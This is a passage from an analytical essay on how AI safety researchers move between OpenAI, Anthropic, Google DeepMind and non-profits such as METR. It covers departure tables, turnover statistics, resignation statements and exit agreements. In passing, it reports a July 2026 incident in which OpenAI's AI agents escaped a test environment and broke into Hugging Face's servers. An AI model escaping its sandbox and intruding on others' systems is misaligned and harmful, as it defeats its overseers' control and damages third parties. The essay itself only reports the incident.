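| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | By August 2026 | Not confirmed | Axios |
| David Robinson | Safety reports and transparency | September 2026 | Not confirmed | Yicai |

Excluding the founders leaves 19 people. Three went to Anthropic (16 percent), two to non-profit work (11 percent), one to a start-up (5 percent) and one to unspecified work outside the major labs (5 percent). None is confirmed to have moved into government. The other 12 (63 percent) have no confirmed destination.

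Three of the seven people with a known destination or plan chose Anthropic. Goldman names seven more researchers without giving their next employers. If all seven followed Leike to Anthropic, its share would be ten out of 14, or 71 percent. If none did, it would be three out of 14, or 21 percent. Several probably did, since Leike was hiring for the kind of work they had been doing. Chang also wrote in July 2026 that several former OpenAI staff had moved to Anthropic, but didn't give their names or jobs.

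A few people are not in the table and could shift the shares a little if counted. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on law and policy, became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, which would be a third move to a non-profit. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had once worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). This might count as another move to Anthropic, but it isn't clear that he did safety work at OpenAI or that he went directly from there to Anthropic.

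Vallone, Leike and Schulman, the only people in the table known to have joined another frontier lab, all went to Anthropic. This fits the idea that safety researchers who still want to work at a frontier lab prefer the one with the best safety reputation. But three people are very few, and each could have had other reasons as well as a concern for safety. Anthropic was growing quickly, and it is in San Francisco, as OpenAI is, so joining it doesn't require moving house.

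The table also shows that many safety researchers had attractive options outside the big labs. Sutskever could raise money for his own company. Kokotajlo forecasts AI progress and Brundage studies policy, and neither needs a large supply of chips for that work. Researchers who need to run experiments on the strongest models have far fewer places to go. Anthropic's share of these researchers could be high because few employers can offer the work, even if its safety reputation has only a small effect on their choice.

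### One former employee's count

The best-known estimate of the 2024 losses comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that about 16 were left. He counted people studying the long-term risks of very powerful systems, but not the OpenAI staff working on the safety of its current products.

Both numbers are rough estimates from one former employee, an open critic of the company who had left four months earlier. He also said that some former superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and it isn't clear how he counted them. Two months later, Meyer wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left by August. That looks like the same estimate applied to a wider group, so it shouldn't count as a second source.

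The names of people who left give some independent support to the figure of about 14 departures. Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Leike and the eight others in Goldman's article make 13 people who had left by late August. Nobody outside the company can tell whether all 13 were among Kokotajlo's 30, but the figure is believable.

To judge how unusual that is, one can compare it with the rate at which OpenAI normally loses staff. SignalFire put the company's two-year retention rate at 67 percent, meaning that 67 of every 100 people hired were still there two years later. Eight months is a third of two years. If people leave at a steady pace, the share who stay for eight months is

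0.67^(8/24) = 0.875

and the other 12.5 percent leave. From a group of 30, that is 3.75 people, or about four. Kokotajlo's figures imply 14, more than three times as many. If each of the 30 had decided independently, with a 12.5 percent chance of leaving, a loss of 14 or more would happen about five times in a million.

Some of that gap could come from the comparison itself. The retention rate follows people from the day they were hired, whereas many of the 30 had been at OpenAI for years and might leave at a different pace. The rate also covers all staff and a somewhat different period. Kokotajlo gave his count because many people had just left, and any group looks unstable when measured right after a run of departures. But the result holds even if the figures are well off. Over a full year, the expected loss would still be only five or six people. If only ten had left in the eight months,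 the chance of losing that many at the usual rate would be about 1 in 400. AGI safety staff therefore seem to have left OpenAI in 2024 much faster than its staff usually leave.

The calculation compares one group at OpenAI with OpenAI's staff as a whole and doesn't include where people went, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic attracted them. The result would be the same if all 14 had gone to universities.

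The timing also suggests that OpenAI drove researchers away more than Anthropic attracted them. Anthropic had been hiring since 2021, and its reputation is not known to have changed sharply in early 2024. OpenAI had changed a great deal. In November 2023 its board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within days, and three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo said that this settled the matter for him, and he described the later exits as people "individually giving up".

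### Why the moves are not independent

Kokotajlo said nobody had coordinated the exits. But the people leaving had a lot in common, so the 14 departures are much weaker evidence than 14 unrelated decisions would be.

Many of them had been counting on the same computing power, which OpenAI had pledged to superalignment and reportedly never delivered. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike's criticism in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, saying that the company would keep doing safety research on different timescales. Altman agreed that it had a lot more to do, but this would have done little to reassure researchers who were waiting for the computing power.

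Then the team lost both its leaders and ceased to exist. Its members had to find new jobs inside or outside OpenAI, which alone would raise the exit rate for a while. Sorkin's ranking corrects for laid-off workers, but these researchers were not quite in that position, since OpenAI offered some of them other work.

When Leike announced his move to Anthropic, he invited people interested in joining his new team to contact him. His former staff at OpenAI knew him and the work, and could expect him to consider them seriously. If several of them followed him, Anthropic's reputation may have mattered mostly because it attracted Leike. They might have followed him to Google DeepMind just as readily.

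Statisticians have a simple formula for how much information a group of linked decisions contains. If n people's choices have a correlation of r with each other, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent choices. Suppose that Leike and seven colleagues from one team all joined the same lab, and that r was 0.5. Those eight moves would be worth 8 / 4.5, or a little under two. The 0.5 is invented, but the point holds for any large correlation: once a team leader has moved, each further colleague who follows adds little to what outsiders know about the lab's reputation.

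Such moves still matter to the lab, because a company that wins over one respected leader may get half a team as well. If a safety reputation persuaded Leike, its commercial value to Anthropic could be much greater than that of one recruit. But a lab would then benefit from impressing a few leaders, which may take something quite different from impressing the whole profession. A promise of chips for their teams might be enough to persuade them.

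### Whom OpenAI hired

OpenAI also recruited safety researchers after the 2020 split. It hired Leike to lead alignment, Heidecke as a safety analyst in 2021 and Kokotajlo in 2022. Richard Ngo joined to work on the long-term future of AI, and Robinson joined around early 2023.

Leike's decision to join OpenAI is especially hard to explain by safety reputation alone. He later wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for safety research, according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*. He joined around the time a prominent group left because it distrusted OpenAI's leaders. Either the split hurt the company's safety reputation less than people now assume, or its computing power and models made up for the damage. Kokotajlo said he didn't regret joining, though he wished he had left sooner.

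OpenAI kept hiring for safety after the 2024 exits. Bakalar joined as head of ethics in late 2025, and a new head of preparedness, whose job is to prepare for severe risks from AI, started in 2026. OpenAI also hired Tomek Korbak, whose background included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and Mikita Balesni from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Korbak and Balesni still chose OpenAI, though they had good reason to know what had happened to its superalignment team.

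These names show that OpenAI could still attract safety researchers, but not whether it replaced the ones it lost. Reporters cover a head of safety's resignation but ignore most junior hires, so dividing named arrivals by named departures would give a far lower ratio than the true one. A useful ratio requires a list of everyone on the safety teams at the start and end of a period, which OpenAI has not published. Even the list of teams is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and the company replied that the team still existed.

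### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, though headlines called all three safety researchers. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident that July, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked for an independent audit.

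OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct with several violations but did not say what they were. It denied that the firings had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three dispute this, and each describes the reason differently:

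- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, in conversation and never in writing, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it.
- Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. A letter from the three says that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people at other companies.

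In the same letter, they deny leaking to a news site worries about OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest model. They also say their abrupt removal has made other staff afraid to speak up. The alleged violations are still secret, so outsiders can't tell which side is right.

In judging what a researcher wanted, who decided on the exit matters more than the cause. OpenAI decided on these three exits, so they belong in a count of its losses but not in a count of people who rejected it. The same applies to Aschenbrenner in 2024 and to Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 for alleged sexual discrimination. She denies the allegation and had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). Adding these five people to the 19 in the table would make the number of voluntary departures look about a quarter larger than it was.

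The statements the three made before losing their jobs are more useful evidence. In September, Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone. Korbak wrote that he disliked much of what the company did but really appreciated being allowed to say so. Both had stayed, though they could presumably have found work at a lab with a better safety reputation. For Korbak at least, the freedom to criticise seems to have been part of the job's appeal.

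Coverage in the week after the letter mentioned no new employer for any of the three. Their next jobs could still be informative, because all three must choose at about the same time and cannot stay where they were. If they go to different places, it will be harder to argue that safety researchers who leave OpenAI naturally go to Anthropic. If all three join Anthropic, the case that it attracts such researchers will be somewhat stronger, though the three are friends and allies in a public dispute and may well decide together.

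## Safety researchers who left Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A safety researcher might leave OpenAI for Anthropic because they dislike OpenAI, because Anthropic attracts them, or both. Departures from Anthropic are a harder test of whether a safety reputation keeps people. If it does, the lab with the strongest reputation should lose few safety researchers, and those who leave should rarely join a competitor with a weaker one. Departures from Google DeepMind are a useful comparison because researchers leaving it can judge OpenAI and Anthropic as outsiders to both.

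### John Schulman's two moves

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, led post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, for the model behind ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 after nearly nine years. In his announcement, quoted by Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, he said he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. He chose Anthropic because people there were working on the subjects that interested him most. Jan Leike had joined Anthropic three months earlier.

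Schulman denied leaving OpenAI over safety, though he often appears in lists of people who did. He wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". He may have wanted to be polite about a company he co-founded, and OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team only that May. If his account is accurate, though, he left because certain work and colleagues attracted him, not because he was unhappy with OpenAI. They could have attracted him even if he didn't think Anthropic was the more careful company.

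Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about five months. In Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company was sad to see him go. In a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves Anthropic*, Schulman praised the research environment, thanked Leike and Dario Amodei, and called his next opportunity "extremely compelling". He was joining the start-up that became Thinking Machines Lab, run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Goldman could not find out why he had left so soon.

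The start-up had not yet announced a name or a clear product, so it can hardly have had a safety reputation. Within half a year, something else mattered more to Schulman than Anthropic's reputation, perhaps seniority, an early stake in a new company or the chance to work with Murati again. Nothing he wrote suggests that Anthropic had disappointed him on safety, so his case is poor evidence that its reputation was undeserved. It is better evidence that a good reputation is not enough to keep a researcher who has many other options.

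Schulman's moves also show a weakness in flow ratios, which divide moves from one lab to another by moves in the opposite direction. He had left Anthropic by February 2025, but a ratio for OpenAI and Anthropic still counts him as a gain for Anthropic because he went to a third company.

Thinking Machines later lost staff to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) in January that these exits had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages". In July, Lilian Weng stepped down from the start-up because of stress and illness and was back at OpenAI within days, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026). Weng had once been OpenAI's vice president for safety and could presumably have found work at Anthropic. She now works on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build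 more capable successors, so it isn't clear that she still counts as a safety researcher.

### Exits from Anthropic in 2026

Dylan Scandinaro's move is the hardest to explain by a lab's reputation for safety. He worked on AI safety at Anthropic until OpenAI hired him early in 2026 as its head of preparedness. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the whole company. OpenAI had advertised the job at a base salary of up to $555,000, according to Tang's *OpenAI names Dylan Scandinaro, who worked on AGI safety at Anthropic*. Nobody has published what he earned at Anthropic or how much equity either company offered him.

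More money and a bigger job would be enough to explain the move. But Scandinaro also wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was not much time to deal with them. Someone who believes this may think he can do more good at the lab with more to fix, as long as it gives him real authority, so a weak safety reputation would not deter him. A lab that wants to hire him would do better to offer him power over its decisions than to spend years building a reputation for caution.

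Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his exit in February. Anthropic told CNN (2026) that he was not in charge of its broader safeguards, though some readers had taken him for its head of safety. He gave no specific reason for leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions", which may be a criticism of Anthropic or of people in general. He did not join a competitor. Global News reports that he planned to write and take a degree in poetry.

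Joe Benton, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, left in late August for METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that his concern was "not about one particular company" and that competition pushes all AI companies to spend too little on safety.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after four months there. His departure got far more attention than the others, and his resignation post drew more than 115 million views. He was a capability researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, though coverage tends to group him with safety researchers. He had come from OpenAI and chose Anthropic for its safety reputation, so he is one of the few named examples that support claim (b), that a safety reputation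 attracts capability researchers too.

Coxon still thought well of Anthropic relative to its competitors. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* relays a WIRED interview in which he called it "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen the company compromise safety, but feared that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. The same reputation could plausibly help with hiring but do little for retention, because an applicant with two offers only has to decide which lab is safer, while an employee deciding whether to stay may also ask whether that lab is safe enough.

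He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he gave all of it up. That makes his stated motive more believable, but we can't tell how much he would have been willing to give up, because the value of the shares is not public and he still holds equity in OpenAI.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic had largely avoided public resignations of this kind until then, and that most such criticism had concerned OpenAI. The change was more gradual than the run of news in September suggests. Benton had already left when Coxon resigned, and wrote his essay that week because of Coxon's post. Shaya Zarkesh, another critic, had left Anthropic months before his letter appeared.

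### Google DeepMind

The offers that people turned down when moving between labs are almost always unknown, but Josh Engels is an exception. According to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, he worked on alignment stress testing (trying to make a model's good behaviour break down) in DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team. He left for METR in August 2026. In *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Engels had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and had turned down both Anthropic and OpenAI.

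A safety researcher turned down an offer from Anthropic, the lab with the best safety reputation, to join a non-profit that probably pays much less. His choice may have had more to do with the work than with his opinion of Anthropic. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) describes Engels and Benton as joining METR to investigate cases where AI systems stray from human instructions or intentions. Engels also wants to examine whether the industry is on track to solve alignment. A lab could employ someone to study that question, but outsiders would have less reason to trust the answer.

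DeepMind's noncompete clauses complicate the comparison because they reportedly delay some researchers' moves to a rival by up to a year. If Engels had one, METR could have employed him long before Anthropic could, but whether he did is not public. Across DeepMind, such clauses would reduce direct moves to Anthropic regardless of how many people wanted to make them, and would favour non-profits and government institutes.

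Bilal Chughtai, who also worked on AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, resigned in September. He said that in his next role he would help more people work effectively on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a much better-known critic, left Google earlier, not long after ChatGPT's release, and began warning about the dangers of AI. Hinton was known for his work on neural networks, not safety research, and he did not join a competitor.

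Earlier moves by safety researchers went in several directions. Leike worked at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can defeat AI models, went from DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025. Neel Nanda worked on interpretability at Anthropic and later came to lead that research at DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the British government's AI safety institute. These are only the best-known names, but they don't suggest a one-way flow to Anthropic. Capability researchers don't all choose the same lab either. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) covers a week in June when DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic.

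### Destinations compared with those of OpenAI's leavers

The table lists the people named above whose departures from safety jobs at Anthropic or DeepMind became public in 2025 or 2026 and whose next step is known. It leaves out Coxon, because of his job, and Zarkesh, who is not confirmed to have done safety work.

| Who | Left | When | Next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | Anthropic | Early 2025 | Thinking Machines, a start-up | Goldman |
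| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | Early 2026 | OpenAI | The Decoder |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | Writing and poetry | Global News |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | August 2026 | METR | Benton |
| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind | 2025 | Anthropic | Carlini's own announcement |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | August 2026 | METR | Kanchwala |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Work on AI risk outside the labs | Kanchwala |

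Two of the seven, Carlini and Scandinaro, went to another frontier lab. Scandinaro was the only one of the four from Anthropic to do so. By comparison, three of the seven safety and policy staff who left OpenAI after 2020 and whose next step is known went to another frontier lab, all to Anthropic. One possible explanation is that people who leave Anthropic, unlike those who leave OpenAI, find no other frontier lab acceptable.

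The numbers are too small for that. Even if the lab a person left didn't affect where they went, OpenAI's group would include at least three of the five moves to a frontier lab, out of these 14 exits, half the time. The dates of the exits fit the pattern better than the labs people left. Four of the eight exits up to the end of 2025 led to a frontier lab, against one of the six in 2026. Perhaps safety researchers had become more wary of all the labs by 2026, or METR had become a more attractive place to work.

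Published exits are also a skewed sample of where researchers go. Those who leave for an independent body often want to explain why, and a public statement may help their new work. Those who take a similar job at another lab have little reason to announce it, and the public might never have heard of Scandinaro's move if he had taken a junior post. Exits to rivals are therefore probably more common than the table suggests.

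The moves between OpenAI and Anthropic still favour Anthropic by three to one. Leike, Schulman and Andrea Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic, while Scandinaro left Anthropic for OpenAI. One more move to OpenAI would halve that ratio, and because OpenAI has more staff, the ratio would favour Anthropic even if researchers had no preference.

### Whether the most worried researchers reject every lab

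Benton, Engels, Chughtai and Coxon all objected more to the race between the companies than to any one company's conduct. One reading is that a safety reputation attracts people who care somewhat about safety, while those who care most eventually reject every lab.

The economists' formula for choosing a job shows how this could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher could earn $1.1 million at OpenAI, $1 million at Anthropic and $400,000 at METR, and that she scores them 0, 1 and 2 for safety. As before, b measures how much she values a point of safety. If the jobs are otherwise alike, she prefers Anthropic to OpenAI when

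b > ln(1.1 / 1.0) = 0.10

and METR to Anthropic when

b > ln(1.0 / 0.4) = 0.92

Anthropic gets everyone in the wide range between those values and loses only people who would give up more than 60 percent of their pay for another point of safety. If alarming incidents then raised everyone's b, some people would move from OpenAI to Anthropic while others moved from Anthropic to METR. Exits to METR are therefore compatible with the claim that Anthropic's reputation helps it recruit, although that reputation isn't enough to keep the people who value safety most.

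This reading is hard to square with the people who stayed, such as Evan Hubinger, who does not seem to care less than Benton does. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, used to manage Benton, and puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger said publicly that Coxon was correct, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

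Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction to Benton. He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, and left in late 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He left a secure job at an independent organization, knowing the objections to working at a frontier lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains the decision and discusses whether people focused on AI safety should work at such labs at all.

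These people may differ less in how worried they are than in where they think they can do the most good. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they quit, but they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. Hubinger and Benton can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to stay. In the formula, they would give the same job different safety scores, so a high b would not predict who leaves.

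A bigger safety budget would probably not have kept most of the people who left in 2026. Coxon thought that Anthropic was not yet cutting corners, and Benton wanted to check the companies from outside. To keep Coxon, Anthropic might have had to slow down, which would cost far more than a research team. A lab may still gain from the budget if it mainly affects researchers in the middle of the range. A lab also suffers less when a researcher goes to a non-profit than to a competitor, although a non-profit that audits AI companies may later publish findings that the lab dislikes.

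### What a few exits can reveal about the exit rate

Three safety researchers, Scandinaro, Sharma and Benton, are known to have left Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has not published how many safety researchers it employed, so the share who left is unknown. OpenAI normally loses about 14 percent of its staff in nine months. At that rate, a lab with 300 safety researchers would lose about 42, so three would be remarkably few. Three departures would match OpenAI's usual rate only if Anthropic had about 21 safety researchers, and it almost certainly has more.

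That doesn't show that Anthropic retains safety staff unusually well, because three is only the minimum number of departures. Most people who leave a company never appear in the news, and the other 39 could have left quietly. Growth also raises the count, since a company that triples its safety staff will have about three times as many departures at the same exit rate, and a few of the additional people who leave will write something that millions read.

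Daniel Kokotajlo estimated how many safety researchers OpenAI had in 2024 and how many left, which is why the exits there stand out from ordinary turnover. No former employee has given a similar count for Anthropic or DeepMind. The named exits show that researchers sometimes leave the lab with the best safety reputation, and that at least one of them chose OpenAI, but without such a count it is unclear how often either happens.

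## Public resignation statements and the limits on what leavers could say

A list of exits doesn't show why people left. Some of them explained their reasons in public, and commentators who think a safety reputation attracts talent rely heavily on those explanations. One way to test the idea is to treat the explanations as a small dataset and record whether each person gave a reason for leaving (a push), gave a reason for choosing the next job (a pull), or mentioned pay.

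### Seven statements

The table covers seven people who explained their decision to leave OpenAI or Anthropic around the time they left. It omits Shaya Zarkesh, whose letter appeared months after he left Anthropic, because later events can change how a person remembers a decision. The table counts a destination as a pull only if the person gave a reason for choosing it.

| Who | Reason for leaving | Reason for the next job | Pay |
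|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI put products ahead of safety, and his team was short of computing power | None | No mention |
| John Schulman, August 2024 | None, and he denied that OpenAI neglected alignment | Hands-on alignment work with people who shared his interests | No mention |
| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | Limits on what he could publish, and no time for important research | More independence at a non-profit | No mention |
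| Joshua Achiam, July 2026 | None, and he said no single incident was behind it | None | No mention |
| Joe Benton, September 2026 | Competition makes every lab spend too little on safety | METR can check the labs from outside | Not as a motive |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pressure to race will lead to cut corners | None | The equity he gave up |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | A culture of speed at OpenAI | None | No mention |

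The statements divide as follows.

| Reasons given | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Push only | 3 | Leike, Coxon, Robinson |
| Pull only | 1 | Schulman |
| Both | 2 | Brundage, Benton |
| Neither | 1 | Achiam |

Five people gave a reason for leaving, and three said what attracted them to their next work. Two of those three, Brundage and Benton, were drawn to work outside the labs. Only Schulman explained what attracted him to another frontier lab, and he wrote about research subjects and colleagues. Nobody in the table said they were joining a lab because it took safety more seriously than their previous one. Coxon said he had chosen Anthropic for that reason, but he had made that move four months earlier.

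Leike's case is the hardest to classify. When he resigned, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about "core priorities for quite some time", Fortune (2024) reported that day. In his post about joining Anthropic later that month, he named research subjects but didn't explain what Anthropic offered that other employers lacked. Counting those subjects as a reason for joining would raise the number of pulls to four.

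Between 2024 and 2026, leavers' criticism widened from one company to the industry. Leike objected to one company's priorities, a problem a researcher can solve by moving to a competitor. Robinson's essay was mostly about OpenAI, which he said relied on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerged. But he also wrote that AI companies in general were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, which no frontier lab has. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Benton and Coxon also blamed the race between companies, and moving to another lab does little to solve that.

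Nobody gave pay as a reason for leaving or for choosing the next job. Coxon mentioned money to show that he was sincere, telling Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Benton mentioned it to vouch for his former manager, Evan Hubinger, who had worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before language models made anyone rich. The absence of pay from their stated reasons is very weak evidence that it didn't matter, because people in any profession rarely announce that they are leaving for more money.

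One weakness of the coding is that it relies on press reports for Brundage, Achiam and Robinson, and a reporter looking for a story may quote the criticism and leave out a duller reason. Another is that the results depend on which people are included. Tech Brew counted at least four prominent people who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within one week in February 2026. One was Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI research scientist who resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and compared the company's direction to Facebook's. Her case is clearly a push, but she was concerned about what happens to people's private conversations, not about a loss of control over AI.

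Mrinank Sharma's letter that week is harder to classify. He wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" but did not say why he was leaving Anthropic, and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* calls the letter cryptic. Depending on how strictly the letter is read, the count of pushes rises by one or two, but the count of people who chose a lab for its safety reputation does not change.

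### A considered reason for joining a lab

Joe Carlsmith wrote about the choice at much greater length when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He gives the job itself as his main reason. Anthropic wanted help with the document that describes Claude's intended character and behavior, and he thought his background suited him especially well to that work. He also wanted to see up close the decisions he had spent years writing about.

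He takes seriously the objection that work on better instructions would help very little if the worst risks come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, as they may. He replies that an obedient system could still cause a catastrophe if people framed its instructions badly, and that many cases will fall between obeying and disobeying.

He then considers several objections to the employer:

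- Anthropic may do more harm than good by speeding up the race. He thinks it probably does more good, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He might take the job even if he were wrong about this, because one person can do useful work inside a harmful institution.
- People who want to restrain AI development should work outside the companies. He supports restraint, but he also wants people to use the time it buys to learn how to make advanced systems safe. He thinks labs can promote restraint too, for instance by sharing evidence of danger.
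- Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. He accepts that this is a real cost and is going anyway.
- Working for a lab limits what a person can say. He negotiated terms in advance, under which Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there but not his other writing. If this stops him from writing what he wants to, he will see it as a strong reason to leave.
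- Salary and equity can bias a person's judgement. He plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably quit or see the shares lose value.

Anthropic's safety reputation played a small but definite part in Carlsmith's decision to work there. He says he is more comfortable at Anthropic than he would be at some of its competitors because he feels better about its attitude to safety. But he does not think the company is safe. He sees a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future, and thinks no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan. He seems to require a tolerable attitude to safety from any employer, and then to choose based on the particular job. A lab that spent heavily on its reputation but had no suitable role for him would probably not have hired him.

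Carlsmith's third objection matters for the talent motive because it suggests that a lab could become less appealing to safety researchers as it attracts more of them. If they believe that too many of them already work at Anthropic, some will go elsewhere to spread the talent around. But Carlsmith also counts having more colleagues with similar concerns as a benefit. Which effect is larger probably varies from person to person.

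The essay has its own biases. Carlsmith showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing, though he was speaking only for himself. People can also find arguments for a decision they have already made, and one reader commented that the essay reads like a full justification for turning the job down. But Carlsmith says what would change his mind, which short posts about a new job almost never do.

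Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, announced his move to Anthropic in May 2026 in a similarly short post. He expected the next few years at the frontier of language models to be "especially formative" and was eager to get back to research (Fortune, 2026). Those are reasons to join any leading lab. Karpathy went to the pretraining team, so he is a capability researcher, as Coxon was, but he gave the research as his reason, whereas Coxon had given safety. One example on each side is too few to settle whether a safety reputation attracts capability researchers.

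### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticise it. The company asked them to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from ever criticising it, and they could not reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). For many, this equity was worth far more than a year's salary.

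The journalist Kelsey Piper made the terms public in Vox the week Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo had left in April without signing and said so publicly. He estimated the equity he expected to lose at about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any company document, and that he was embarrassed by it and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back. She also reported that some people had been given seven days to sign, and that OpenAI could bar former staff from the sales where they could turn their shares into cash. This was a serious threat because OpenAI was not publicly traded and its shares were otherwise hard to sell.

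Within days, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the clause bound both sides, and it dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

When William Saunders left OpenAI's superalignment team in February 2024, he posted a short account of his work there without saying why he was leaving, and answered "no comment" when someone asked. That summer, after OpenAI had released former staff from the agreement, he compared the company to the builders of the Titanic. Anyone coding only his February post would have recorded nothing pushing him out of OpenAI. He may have had other reasons to wait, but the change is what one would expect if the agreement had been keeping people quiet.

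Critical statements about OpenAI became more common in 2024 for two reasons that are hard to separate. People had more to object to after the superalignment team collapsed, and they risked less by objecting once OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Leike wrote his criticism before that release, so he may have been risking his equity, though it isn't public whether he had signed an agreement.

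Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith thinks this was bad, and says the company has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. He also thinks an early public comment on the company's behalf was misleading about them, though its author later clarified it. Because of the agreements, the silence of Anthropic's early leavers is weaker evidence that they were content. But the agreements can't explain why so few people criticised the company in 2025, after it had dropped them.

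### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Most people who leave a lab publish nothing about why. At OpenAI's usual turnover, a company with 4,000 employees would lose more than 700 a year, and only a handful would explain their reasons publicly. People who leave in anger or alarm are much more likely to write an essay than people who leave for practical reasons, such as a shorter commute.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people leave a lab and that 20 of them leave over safety. One in four of those 20 publishes a statement, compared with one in 40 of the rest. That gives

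20 × 1/4 = 5 statements about safety

80 × 1/40 = 2 statements about something else

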